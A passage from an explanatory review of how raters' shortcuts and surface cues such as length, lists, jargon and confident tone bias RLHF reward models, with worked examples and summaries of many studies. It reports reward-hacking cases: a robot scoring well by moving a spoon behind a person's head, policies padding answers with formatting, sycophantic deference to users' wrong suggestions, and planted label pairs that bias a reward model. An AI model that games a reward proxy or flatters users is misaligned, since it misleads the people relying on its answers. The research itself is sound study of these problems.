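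When raters provide evidence about facts, a shared rule is especially harmful because it removes the benefit of asking several people. If five raters each have a 70% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. If all five pick the longer answer, the majority is right only as often as the longer answer is, and adding more raters won't help.

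If a developer wants to know which answer people in a community will like at first glance, quick ratings may be the right evidence. But they are poor evidence of what the same people would find offensive or useful after reading the whole answer.

A shortcut is hardest to correct when raters have the authority to decide. Citizens' votes count even if they cast them for bad reasons, and a company that discards ratings it considers careless may be taking back a decision it claimed to have handed over. Coyne does allow limits on raters' discretion, in that a verdict about harm must reflect a reasonable view of what harm is. A rater who chose by length alone would fail that condition, because the choice wouldn't reflect any view about harm.

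Coyne recommends separating these roles and designing the rating process differently for each. Designers could decide whether a model sounds excited or neutral, people with relevant knowledge could check a medication dose, and a representative group could decide whether the model should take a position on a disputed election. The same habit of choosing longer answers could be harmless when judging style, dangerous when checking a dose, and a failure to do the job when deciding the political question.

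## Can a reward model tell a shortcut from a value?

A reward model cannot tell a shortcut from a value using raters' choices alone. A rater who always picks the longer answer produces the same labels whether they do it to save reading time or because they actually want longer answers. A small worked example shows how much such a habit can influence the model even when most ratings are careful.

### A worked example

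Suppose the two answers in every pair differ by one unit of substance and one unit of length. In 60% of ratings, the rater reads carefully and picks the better answer 75% of the time, whatever its length. In the other 40%, the rater follows a shortcut rule and always picks the longer answer.

When the better answer is also the longer one, it wins 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 = 85% of the time. In a conflict pair, where the better answer is shorter, only the careful ratings can favour it, so it wins 0.6 × 0.75 = 45% of the time.

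The reward model scores each answer using one weight for substance and one for length. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a win rate of P corresponds to a score gap of log(P / (1 − P)), so the best-fitting weights satisfy

substance + length = log(0.85 / 0.15) = 1.73

substance − length = log(0.45 / 0.55) = −0.20

The solution is about 0.77 for substance and 0.97 for length. Careful ratings alone would have given 1.10 and 0.

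Length gets the larger weight even though most ratings ignored it, because a rule applied every time affects the weights more than a noisy judgement does. Careful raters are right three times in four, 25 percentage points above chance. Shortcut raters pick the longer answer every time, 50 points above chance. Careful ratings make up 60% of the total, so they contribute 60% of 25 points, or 15. Shortcut ratings make up the other 40% and contribute 40% of 50 points, or 20.

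In this example, the longer answer wins conflict pairs once shortcuts make up more than a third of ratings. In general, if careful raters are right with probability p, the threshold is 1 − 1/(2p). It is 44% when they are right 90% of the time, but only 17% when they are right 60% of the time. A shared rule therefore needs a smaller share of ratings to outweigh careful judgment on hard comparisons, where a shortcut may also save raters the most work.

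| Shortcut ratings | Better answer wins when longer | Better answer wins when shorter | Weight on substance | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 1.10 | 0 |
| 10%, all for the longer answer | 77.5% | 67.5% | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| 20%, all for the longer answer | 80% | 60% | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| 40%, all for the longer answer | 85% | 45% | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| 40%, half for longer and half for shorter | 65% | 65% | 0.62 | 0 |

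In the last row, the opposing rules cancel out, which leaves no preference for length but weakens the signal about substance. A rule therefore biases the model only to the extent that raters share it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a related result about "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input. If hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer, Bradley-Terry training generally still ranks the answers correctly.

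### Why an ordinary test can favour the wrong model

Developers usually test a reward model on labels they held back from training. Suppose the longer answer is also the better one in 80% of pairs. In those pairs, a model that uses only length and a model that uses only substance pick the same answer, and both match 85% of the labels. In the other 20%, where the shorter answer is better, the length model matches 55% of the labels and the substance model 45%. Overall, the length model matches 79% of the labels and the substance model 77%.

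The length model therefore scores slightly higher on the ordinary test, even though it ignores substance. More labels from the same raters would only make the 2-point difference more certain. Testing on careful ratings would reverse the result, with the substance model scoring 75% and the length model 65%.

The example also assumes that the reward model can measure substance as easily as length. If it could detect only length, it would give length a weight of 1.32, which would combine the effects of length and substance. Even with no shortcut ratings, that model would give length a weight of 0.62, because longer answers are usually better in these pairs.

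Tien, He and colleagues (2022) show in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that a reward model can predict preferences accurately and still produce robots that perform badly, even when the labels contain no human error. They generated preferences from a known reward for three simulated robot tasks. The learned rewards predicted 93% to 98% of held-out preferences. But robots trained on them succeeded in only 10% of attempts at reaching a target, 60% at feeding a person and 1% at scratching an itch, compared with 83%, 99% and 97% for robots trained on the true reward.

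In the feeding task, most of the recorded movements approached the person's mouth from the front. Moving the spoon further forward usually brought it closer to the mouth, and the learned reward kept increasing even after the spoon had passed the mouth. The robot therefore scored well by moving the spoon behind the person's head. These robots are much simpler than language models, but the example shows why a reward that predicts preferences between existing options may still be a poor target for new behaviour.

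### What optimising the score does

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of the final training stage, in which

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(k × score)

The number k sets how strongly training favours high-scoring answers. Suppose that, for some question, the language model starts out equally likely to write a good short answer or a poor long one. With the weights from the worked example, the poor answer scores 0.20 higher. Its probability rises from 50% to 55% when k is 1, 73% when k is 5, and 88% when k is 10. Strong optimisation can therefore make the model almost always do what only a narrow majority of raters preferred.

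Optimisation also improves substance when the model can combine it with length. If the model is equally likely to write good long, good short, poor long and poor short answers, setting k to 3 raises the share of good answers from 50% to 91% and the share of long ones from 50% to 95%. A developer could see real improvement on such questions while the model got worse on those that need a short answer.

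Shapira and colleagues show that optimisation makes a trait more common when answers with the trait tend to receive higher scores, and that the highest scores matter more as optimisation gets stronger. A few extremely high-scoring answers can therefore spread a trait that scores poorly on average. But optimisation can do little to spread a trait that the starting model almost never shows, so a model that consistently behaves well before optimisation has some protection.

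Length is a further problem because answers can keep getting longer. The training pairs in the example differ by only one unit of length, but a reward model that applies the same weight beyond that range adds 0.97 to the reward for every extra unit. Three extra units add 2.90, enough to outweigh a loss of three units of substance. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites earlier work in which RLHF greatly enlarged a slight preference for length in the data.

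### Why more labels do not settle the question

Suppose the 40% of ratings that always favour length come from people who sincerely want the longest answer. Every label would stay the same, but the length weight would reflect a value rather than a shortcut. Testing pairs of equal length could show that the fitted formula is slightly wrong. It predicts that the better answer wins 68% of the time, but the actual rate would be 65%, assuming shortcut raters guess when lengths are equal. This would still not show whether the raters behind the 40% were saving effort or preferred longer answers.

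Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) study a general version of this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into a reward (what the person wants) and a planner (how the person turns wants into actions). They prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward, because a planner could ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour.

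A rater who always picks the longer answer could want long answers and choose well, or want good answers and use length as a guide. They could also want short answers and always choose wrongly, or want nothing in particular and act from habit. All four explanations fit every label equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann assume complete knowledge of the person's behaviour, so the problem would remain even with unlimited data.

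Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behavior doesn't rule out absurd explanations, because some of them are among the simplest. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Reversing both the reward and the planner in a sensible account, for instance, adds almost nothing to the program's length, yet in the reversed account, the person wants the opposite and always fails to get it. They also claim that the sensible account is more complex than the simplest absurd ones, but this is less certain because they support it with qualitative arguments, not a proof.

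People still manage to judge one another's wishes and mistakes, often in similar ways. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. A developer who treats raters' preference for length as a shortcut is making such an assumption, which may be sensible but does not come from the labels.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, studies a narrower version of the problem that is closer to ordinary rating work:

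log-odds of a choice = default + attention × difference in considered value

The default covers influences such as position and format, and attention determines how much the real difference between two answers affects the choice. If raters split evenly, the answers may be equally good, or one may be much better in a way few raters noticed. Xing proves that choices alone generally cannot separate value, attention and defaults. A consistent preference for a familiar format can even fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly.

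Uneven attention can also put the answers in the wrong order even when most raters get every pair right. Suppose answer A is best, B is second and C is worst. B's advantage over C is easy to see, so B beats C 70% of the time. A's advantages take careful reading to notice, so A beats B and C only 55% of the time each. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if every pair appears equally often, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their average win rate. B averages 57.5% and A only 55%, so the reward model ranks B first.

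Xing gives a similar example and looks for signs of the problem in Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between AI answers. The votes contained cyclic patterns, as in rock-paper-scissors, that were too large to be sampling noise and that no single score per model could reproduce. This is good evidence that one score leaves something out, but it doesn't establish that limited attention caused the cycles, because differences in taste could also produce them.

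### Which assumptions or data would help?

A developer who knew that 40% of ratings always favoured the longer answer could undo the effect exactly. Removing those 40 ratings from every 100 leaves 60 careful ratings, and the better answer wins 45 of them, or 75%, both when it is longer and in conflict pairs, where it is shorter. The shortcut ratings would then be wasted labels, but they would not bias the result.

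*Human irrationality* (2021) reports that, in simulations, wrongly assuming that people choose rationally apart from random mistakes harmed reward inference much more than the irrational behaviour itself did. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives an example in which a shopper buys a product in flashy packaging because they cannot properly evaluate the cheaper one. A robot that doesn't account for this will conclude that the shopper values flashy packaging.

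Raters' choices can also depend on what they believe about the AI. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can take a quick road beside a cliff or a slower, safer one. A rater who expects perfect driving may prefer the cliff road, and a less capable car trained on that preference could drive off the edge. In the paper's human study, changing people's beliefs about an AI's abilities significantly changed their preferences, so shortcuts and values are not the only influences on raters' choices.

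Developers will never have a perfect model of how people choose. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how much this matters when an AI learns from people's actions rather than their comparisons. In the worst case, a tiny error in the model of the person can cause a very large error in the learned reward, but this requires a bias that falls on exactly the actions in the dataset. If people's choices respond smoothly enough to changes in what they value, the average error in the learned reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person.

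The worked example resembles the hopeful case because the length weight rises gradually with each extra 10% of shortcuts. But a gradual change can still reverse a verdict, as it does in conflict pairs when shortcuts exceed one third of ratings.

Some methods build an assumption about raters into training. *BA-DPO* (2026) treats raters' bias as an amount added for an attribute the developer names in advance, so the bias can be removed. In the worked example, this would mean dropping the 0.97 for length and keeping the 0.77 for substance. This correction is right if the 40% were taking a shortcut, but it overrules them if they wanted longer answers.

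*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) instead estimates the scores and each rater's reliability together. Such methods can reduce the influence of people who answer at random, but they could fail when raters share a rule. If the same 40% of raters always picked the longer answer, a model with one set of scores and a reliability for each rater would fit the labels best by treating those raters as the most reliable, because their choices are perfectly consistent. Reliability estimates based on consistency therefore need some independent check on how the consistent raters choose their answers.

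Siththaranjan and colleagues' reward model estimates a range of possible scores for each answer, which can reveal disagreement that a single score would not show. They tested it on Anthropic's comparisons, some of which judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version, the share of variation that the answers explained was 0.89 for helpfulness and 0.77 for harmlessness, but 0.53 when they combined the two without marking which comparisons were which. The same method might detect a mixture of careful and shortcut ratings, but it would not identify which ratings were which, and it might miss a rule that every rater followed.

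Another option is to record more than raters' choices, such as their response times. In a separate test, Xing used data on visual comparisons that included people's response times and gaze. Response times gave information about the size of a difference that single choices did not. But a rater could respond quickly because the comparison was easy or because they used a shortcut, so careful second ratings of conflict pairs would be more direct evidence.

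### Models that beat the judges they copy

A model can be more accurate than the people it learned from, which is a serious reason for optimism about reward models. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, tested this with 29 clinical psychologists who judged from 11 personality-test scores whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the scores to each psychologist's judgements, without using the true diagnoses, and then compared the psychologists' judgements and the models' predictions with those diagnoses.

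The models beat 86% of the psychologists they copied. The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for their models. When Goldberg fitted the models to a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, they still beat the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons. The models did better because people judge the same case differently when they are tired or distracted, while a formula applies their usual approach every time.

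*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reviews similar results. In one study, 80 students predicted other students' grades from ten measures, such as test scores. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real grades, and models of their predictions reached 0.50. But formulas with random weights reached 0.51, and formulas with equal weights reached 0.60. Dawes had already reported in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972) that random weights worked well.

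Much of the gain therefore came from using sensible cues consistently, rather than from discovering exactly how the judges weighed them. The researchers had also given the formulas an important advantage by setting every cue to count in the right direction. Length has no single right direction, since more detail can improve a medical explanation but ruin a one-line summary.

The worked example shows both the benefit and the danger. The table assumes that the longer answer is better in 80% of pairs and that the reward model always picks the answer with the higher score.

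| Shortcut ratings | Raters pick the better answer | Reward model picks the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 100% |
| 40%, half for longer and half for shorter | 65% | 100% |
| 20%, all for the longer answer | 76% | 100% |
| 40%, all for the longer answer | 77% | 80% |

Random mistakes and opposing rules cancel out when the model combines many ratings. In the last row, the model is still more accurate than the raters overall, but it picks the worse answer in every conflict pair, where the raters were right 45% of the time. The raters got some of those pairs right because careful judgement sometimes overrode the shortcut, and the model has removed that inconsistency.

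With 20% shortcuts, the model gets every ordinary pair right, but length still has a weight of 0.49. An answer that is two units longer and one unit worse than its rival would score higher, so optimisation could bring back the preference for longer answers.

Pooling many judges has a similar limit. The average judgement of Goldberg's 29 psychologists correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses. Modelling that average lowered the correlation slightly, to 0.33, because averaging had already removed most of the noise. Goldberg quotes a warning from Lee Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a model of their judgements will reproduce it.

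Newer research on "weak-to-strong generalization" examines when a capable AI model can outperform a weaker one that supplied its training labels. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies cases where a misleading cue usually accompanies the right answer, as when most pictures of cows show a pasture. In its mathematical analysis, the stronger model always outperforms the weaker one, given enough examples, if exceptions such as a cow in a desert are equally common in both models' training data. If they are not, the stronger model can fail to improve on the weaker one even with unlimited examples.

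The teacher in this analysis could learn the right answer with enough data, and the student does better because it uses data more efficiently. A rater who always picks the longer answer makes a different kind of error, and more labels from that rater would only repeat it.

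## Do trained reward models carry their raters' shortcuts?

Many trained reward models give higher scores to responses with the cues that attract raters, including length, lists and a confident tone. Whether they learned this from raters' shortcuts is much less certain. To test this directly, researchers could find raters who follow a particular rule, train one reward model on their labels and another on careful labels for the same pairs, and compare how much the cue raises each model's scores. No published study appears to have done this.

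*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) is the closest work on this question, but it is a research plan with no results yet. It suggests that stressful or distressing work may gradually change what raters reward. If working conditions push most raters in the same direction, averaging their ratings would not remove the change, just as it does not remove a shared shortcut rule, even if the raters never influence one another. The paper makes five predictions and describes a way to check public models.

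Other studies each cover one part of the route from a rater's habit to a model's score.

### From working habits to a trained model

In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) found that language models trained on examples written by some people did poorly on examples written by others, so the models may have learned the writers' habits along with the task.

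In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) asked whether effort-saving habits could be part of the problem. They paid 73 Mechanical Turk workers to write 1,225 multiple-choice questions about short Wikipedia passages. Because the workers never compared answers, the study can show that low-effort work affects a model, but not that a rater's preference for length does.

The researchers recorded how long each worker spent and how much they typed. They also noted four other possible signs of a shortcut: listing the correct option first, taking the answer from the passage's first or last sentence, reusing the same wording across questions, and copying from the passage. Because any of these signs could have an innocent explanation, the researchers checked them by giving 49 of the workers cognitive reflection tests, which are puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. The signs correlated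 moderately with the test scores, and a measure that combined them correlated most strongly. But these tests also reflect reasoning ability, so some workers who seemed to be taking shortcuts may have found the job harder.

Models that were not given the passage did better on questions from the heaviest users of shortcuts than on the other questions. One such model answered 42% of all the questions correctly, when guessing would give 25%.

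Malaviya and colleagues then trained models on questions from the heaviest third of users and tested them on everyone else's. They repeated this for each of the six signs and for the combined measure.

| Source of the training questions | Combined measure | Average of all seven comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Heaviest users of shortcuts | 83.4% correct | 85.1% correct |
| Randomly chosen workers | 86.9% correct | 87.5% correct |
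| All workers mixed together | 87.5% correct | 87.5% correct |

Training on heavy users' questions lowered performance by about two percentage points on average. The exception was repeated wording, which made no real difference. The training sets had only 332 to 415 questions, and the heavy users' questions were also more often invalid, which would harm a model whatever made them invalid.

The bottom two rows show that models did no better when the same people wrote both the training and the test questions. This is surprising, because models that learn each writer's habits should do better in that case. Malaviya and colleagues nevertheless describe their results as replicating the 2019 finding. In this dataset, it did matter whether the writers were heavy users of shortcuts.

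The study also gives limited evidence on whether shortcuts develop during a task. The signs of shortcuts hardly changed as workers wrote more questions, with average correlations between −0.09 and 0.02. But each worker was supposed to write at most 32 questions, which is a short job compared with commercial rating.

Workers who take shortcuts may differ from other workers in many ways, but researchers can assign rating screens at random. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) did this for *Annotation Sensitivity*, in the experiment on hate speech and offensive language that compared one screen with two. They assigned 917 participants to five versions of the screen, then trained a separate set of classifiers on the labels from each version.

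People who saw both labels on one screen called 51.6% of tweets offensive, while people who used the four versions that split up the questions called 54.4% to 59.0% offensive. Classifiers trained on labels from the four split versions agreed with one another about offensive language at 0.86 to 0.90, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They agreed with the single-screen classifier at only 0.68 to 0.75. There was no such divide for hate speech.

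Since the tweets were the same, this is good evidence that changing how people work can alter what a model learns. It is weaker evidence that the model learns a particular habit of theirs. A classifier that had learned the habits specific to one screen should have been best at predicting new labels from that screen, but Kern and colleagues found no such advantage. The single screen may also have changed how people understood "offensive" rather than how much effort they made.

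### Planting a preference in the labels

The step from labels to reward model is easier to test, because researchers can write the labels themselves. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) took a large set of comparisons labelled by GPT-4 and removed every pair containing bold text or lists. They then added a few pairs of answers that were identical except that one used bold text or a list, and labelled the formatted answer as better. They tested each resulting reward model on 200 new pairs that differed only in that format. An unbiased model would score the formatted version higher about half the time.

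| Training data | Chose the bold version | Chose the list version |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs with the formats removed | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% of planted pairs added | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% of planted pairs added | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% of planted pairs added | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| Ordinary data, formats left in | 89.0% | 92.5% |

The dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so about 100 planted pairs were enough to raise the preference for lists from 51% to 71.5%. When two answers are identical apart from a list, a reward model can only fit the label by scoring the list higher. The cleaned data also contained no lists, so none of its pairs contradicted the planted ones. A hundred careless ratings would not necessarily have the same effect, because real answers differ in dozens of respects and other pairs would contradict the preference for lists.

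The bottom row is closer to ordinary practice. When the researchers left the formatted answers in the training data, the reward model chose lists 92.5% of the time. Removing those pairs almost eliminated the preference, so the model had learned it from the labelled comparisons. Because GPT-4 supplied the labels, the result shows how a labeller's preference reaches a reward model, but not that human raters prefer lists.

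Zhang and colleagues report results for two similar models trained after deleting every pair with bold text or lists. One chose bold text 57.5% of the time (top row), and the other 49.0%. They conclude from the first result that some preference for bold text survives even when no training pair contains it, which would mean the preference has a source other than the labels. But the second model showed no such preference, so the first model's may be chance.

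Existing models' preferences match their training data in some cases but not in others. In one collection of 700,000 pairs, emojis appeared in 0.49% of winning answers and 0.61% of losing ones. A reward model trained on that collection chose the emoji version of an answer only 15% of the time, a strong bias given the tiny imbalance in the data. Another model, Zephyr, had no preference for lists although its training labels favoured them, and it favoured exclamation marks although its labels slightly disfavoured them. The paper describes both models as consistent with their data, which is hard to reconcile with Zephyr's results.

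After further training with the deliberately biased reward models, Zhang and colleagues' language models wrote more bold text and more lists. The effect was larger when the language model kept generating new answers for the reward model to score, because it could then learn to add formatting, which is easier than improving the content.

### When the model disagrees with people

If reward models only copied people's preferences, they should agree with people about isolated features. In the experiment with exaggerated length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness, Bharadwaj and colleagues showed the same pairs of answers to four reward models and to people. A language model made each pair by rewriting an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewriting the result to remove it. Because both versions had been rewritten, the side effects of rewriting should largely cancel out.

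The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of these tests. That rate is high, given that choosing at random would produce disagreement about half the time, although some disagreement is inevitable when three people vote on two very similar answers. Disagreement exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness and was lowest for lists, which most people also liked.

To look for the source, the researchers measured each feature in a sample of the reward models' training examples, such as by counting words or word fragments for length and recording whether an answer contained a list. They then calculated how strongly differences in each feature correlated with the label. Jargon, for example, was slightly more common in the preferred answers. In the rewritten pairs, the exaggerated features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The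 models thus tended to reward features that people mildly disliked in isolation.

A reward model can learn a shortcut that its raters didn't take. A careful rater may choose an answer full of technical terms because its author clearly understands the subject. Jargon and expertise appear together in the training data, so a reward model can learn to reward the jargon, which is easier to detect. When a rewritten answer adds jargon but no expertise, the model still rewards it, even though people notice that the added expertise is missing.

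Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct the models with counterexamples. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had a language model add it to the losing answer, and kept the original winner. Training on these pairs teaches a model not to prefer a worse answer just because it has the feature.

| Feature | Change in conflict with the human majority |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | Fell by 22.8 percentage points |
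| Jargon | Fell by 17.1 points |
| Length | Fell by 3.4 points |
| Flattery and agreement | Rose from 40.6% to 44.4% |
| Lists | Rose from 12.6% to 17.3% |
| Average | Fell from 39.4% to 32.5% |

The models' scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. The method worked where the models had favored a feature much more than people did. Models and people already agreed about lists, so training on examples in which the list always loses made the models favor lists too little. A developer therefore needs to know what people think of a feature before deciding to train against it.

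### General rules and memorised exceptions

A reward model can get a pair right because it has learned a general rule or because it has memorised that pair. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, separated the two by training the same model 25 times on different parts of a dataset. Each pair was in the training data 20 times and absent five times. They measured memorisation as

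memorisation = average probability given to the human choice when the pair was in training − average probability when it was not

Suppose the models give the human choice in a pair a probability of 0.9 if they were trained on that pair and 0.3 if they weren't. The difference of 0.6 means they get the pair right mostly by memorizing it. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.85, the models can get the pair right from a general rule, without training on it.

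The researchers did this with the PRISM ratings and a second public dataset, Community Alignment, together about 195,000 pairs, and looked for features associated with memorisation. The models tended to predict people's choice of a longer or more complex answer without having seen the pair, but to predict the choice of a simpler answer only after training on the pair. In the most heavily memorised PRISM pairs, the chosen answer was typically brief, sometimes a single word.

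The models seem to have learned "longer is better" as a rule and memorised people's choices of short answers as exceptions. On new answers, they can apply only the rule. A developer who tests a reward model on its training pairs would miss this problem, because the memorised exceptions make the model look sensitive to context. Similarly, the models readily predicted that people would choose an answer that did what the user asked, but had to memorise cases in which people preferred a refusal.

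Verhoeven and colleagues held out all of a person's ratings together, so they tested the rule about length on raters left out of the training data, and it held for them too. Many raters therefore share the rule, though it is not necessarily a shortcut.

Much of what the models memorized was also pairs in which people strongly preferred one answer. Memorizing these pairs lowers the training loss, since the model can safely push the two answers' scores further apart, but it does little for unseen pairs. An ideal model would apply general rules to the easy cases and memorize the close ones, where a rater's careful judgement adds most.

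These associations don't prove that length caused the models' predictions. AI systems scored most of the features, and five runs without a pair give only a rough estimate of how well the models generalise. The main models had about a billion parameters, but a reduced version of the experiment with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

### Length and confidence in newer reward models

Length was the first of these biases to attract wide attention. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) is usually cited for finding that longer answers tend to win in preference data. Verhoeven and colleagues also cite it among studies in which developers could replace the reward model with a simple measure of a surface feature with little loss. If rewarding length works nearly as well as rewarding predicted preferences, much of what the reward model contributes may be a preference for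 length.

By 2026 the bias no longer always ran in that direction. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five openly available reward models on school maths problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a padded correct answer (477 words). Padding should not affect whether a model prefers the correct answer to the wrong one.

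An older reward model did no better than chance on answers of normal length, but chose the correct answer much more often when it was padded. It was rewarding the padding rather than the mathematics. Several newer models chose the correct answer less often when it was padded. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected. A model that penalises length can prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

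One of the newer models that penalised padding in maths still tended to score longer answers higher on a broad set of prompts. Its correlation between length and score was 0.27, compared with 0.61 for the older model. The remaining correlation may reflect quality, since longer answers are often better.

The preference for confidence was more uniform across models. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. All five models preferred a plainly stated wrong answer to the same answer with the hedge, although the hedged version would be safer for a reader. Hedging a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. Crowd workers similarly found fewer errors in confident answers, but the match could be a coincidence, since none of those workers labelled data for these models.

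All five models also deferred to users' wrong suggestions. On questions that a model answered correctly by itself, it favoured a wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases when the user had suggested that answer.

Studies disagree on whether single features have strong effects. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, studied models trained on Anthropic's comparisons and found that features such as length and refusal had weak effects individually but mattered more in combination.

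### Where else could the bias come from?

A reward model may be more biased than its raters even if their ratings are its only source of bias. Lists won 65.5% of the relevant training comparisons that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this corresponds to a bonus of log(0.655 / 0.345), or about 0.64 points. A model that adds 0.64 to the score of every answer with a list will score the list version higher in every pair that is otherwise equal. Reward models chose the list version in 89.5% of tests, but they may only have been applying the raters' average preference more consistently than people do.

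Simple copying can't explain cases where the model and the people lean in opposite directions, as they did on average across the five features. Either the feature accompanied something valuable in the training data, as jargon can accompany expertise, or the preference came from somewhere other than these raters. The training labels also came from different people than those who judged the rewritten pairs, and their tastes may have differed.

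Developers build a reward model from an existing language model, which brings its own tendencies. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma on the same preference data with the same settings. They then used them to score every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built from Llama ranked words about freedom and achievement relatively high, while those built from Gemma leaned towards love and friendship. The language models showed the same difference before any preference training.

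More preference data narrowed the gap, which had largely closed after about 100,000 comparisons, although a third language model, Qwen, still differed from the other two at that point. The experiment shows that two reward models can disagree for reasons unrelated to their raters. It tested words about values, so it doesn't show that a preference for length or lists comes from the base model, but a developer could use the same design to test for inherited preferences about length.

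Many preference datasets contain labels from AI models. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 usually favoured formatting more strongly than people did. In votes from a public site, bold text appeared in 7.6% of the answers people preferred and 4.5% of those they rejected. In a dataset that GPT-4 judged, the figures were 42.8% and 16.8%. The comparison is rough because the datasets contain different answers, but GPT-4 also chose the bold version of an otherwise identical answer 89.5% of the time. The Skywork collection used to train Bharadwaj and colleagues' four reward models combines several datasets, and any AI-written labels in it would make it less certain that those models' biases came from human raters.

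**The mix of answers.** The answers in PRISM came from many language models, and people liked some of these models much more than others. Verhoeven and colleagues found that which models had written the two answers explained more about the reward models' performance than any other feature in that dataset. The reward models seem to have recognised the style of the popular language models. If the best language models in a dataset write long answers, a reward model will learn to favour length even if every rater reads every word. Fein and colleagues found a weaker effect of language model style in all five of their reward models, where scores had an average correlation of about 0.1 with how typical an answer was of a particular language model.

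**Noise.** Random errors in the labels can also increase a reward model's reliance on length, as Wu's experiment with reversed labels suggested.

One possible explanation is taste, meaning that raters like the feature and still like it after reflection. This fits lists best, since people also chose them in the rewritten pairs. If it is right, a reward model that favours lists is doing roughly what its raters want, although it will probably also favour them where they are unsuitable, such as in a letter of condolence. Taste is a poor explanation for jargon and vagueness, since the reward models' choices differed from those of the majority of people in more than half of the tests.

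## How can a rater's private rule be detected?

A rater who always picks the longer answer can do very well on the usual quality checks. Suppose a company mixes in test pairs with known verdicts, and the longer answer is better in 80% of them. The table compares a careful rater who is right 75% of the time and makes mistakes at random, a rater who guesses, and a rater who always picks the longer answer.

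| Rater | Score on the test pairs | Same verdict when a pair is repeated | Agreement with a similar rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 75% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the longer answer | 80% | 100% | 100% |

The rater with the shortcut ranks first on every check. Real careful raters would be more consistent than shown here, because a confusing pair tends to mislead them the same way twice, but they could not be more consistent than a rater who never varies.

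Checks for careless survey answers have a similar weakness. Welz and Alfons (2023), in *When Respondents Don't Care Anymore*, list three signs of carelessness: inconsistent answers, long runs or repeating patterns, and impossibly fast responses. A rater who always picks the longer answer might show only the third sign, because their choices are consistent and their clicks look varied as the longer answer switches sides.

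Finding a rater's private rule requires measuring how that person's choices depend on particular cues. Testing the reward model on held-back labels isn't enough. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that if those labels come from the same raters, they contain the same bias.

### Policy capturing

Policy capturing uses a person's verdicts to infer how they make judgements. Researchers show each person many cases that vary on the same cues, then fit a separate regression for each person to estimate how much each cue affects their verdicts.

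*Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) traces the method to a 1955 paper by Hammond. That paper adapted the psychologist Egon Brunswik's "lens model", in which people cannot observe what they want to know and must infer it from imperfect cues. In one early study, ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from their responses to inkblots. Formulas fitted to half the patients predicted the clinicians' judgements of the other half with a median correlation of 0.85. The formulas also showed that some clinicians relied on cues that had nothing to do with intelligence.

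When the right answers are known, the lens model equation separates the reasons for a person's accuracy:

r = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

- r is the correlation between the person's judgements and the truth.
- Re is how well a weighted sum of the cues can predict the truth.
- Rs is how well a weighted sum of the cues can predict the person's judgements.
- G is the correlation between the predictions of those two weighted sums.
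- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained, and it is usually small enough to ignore.

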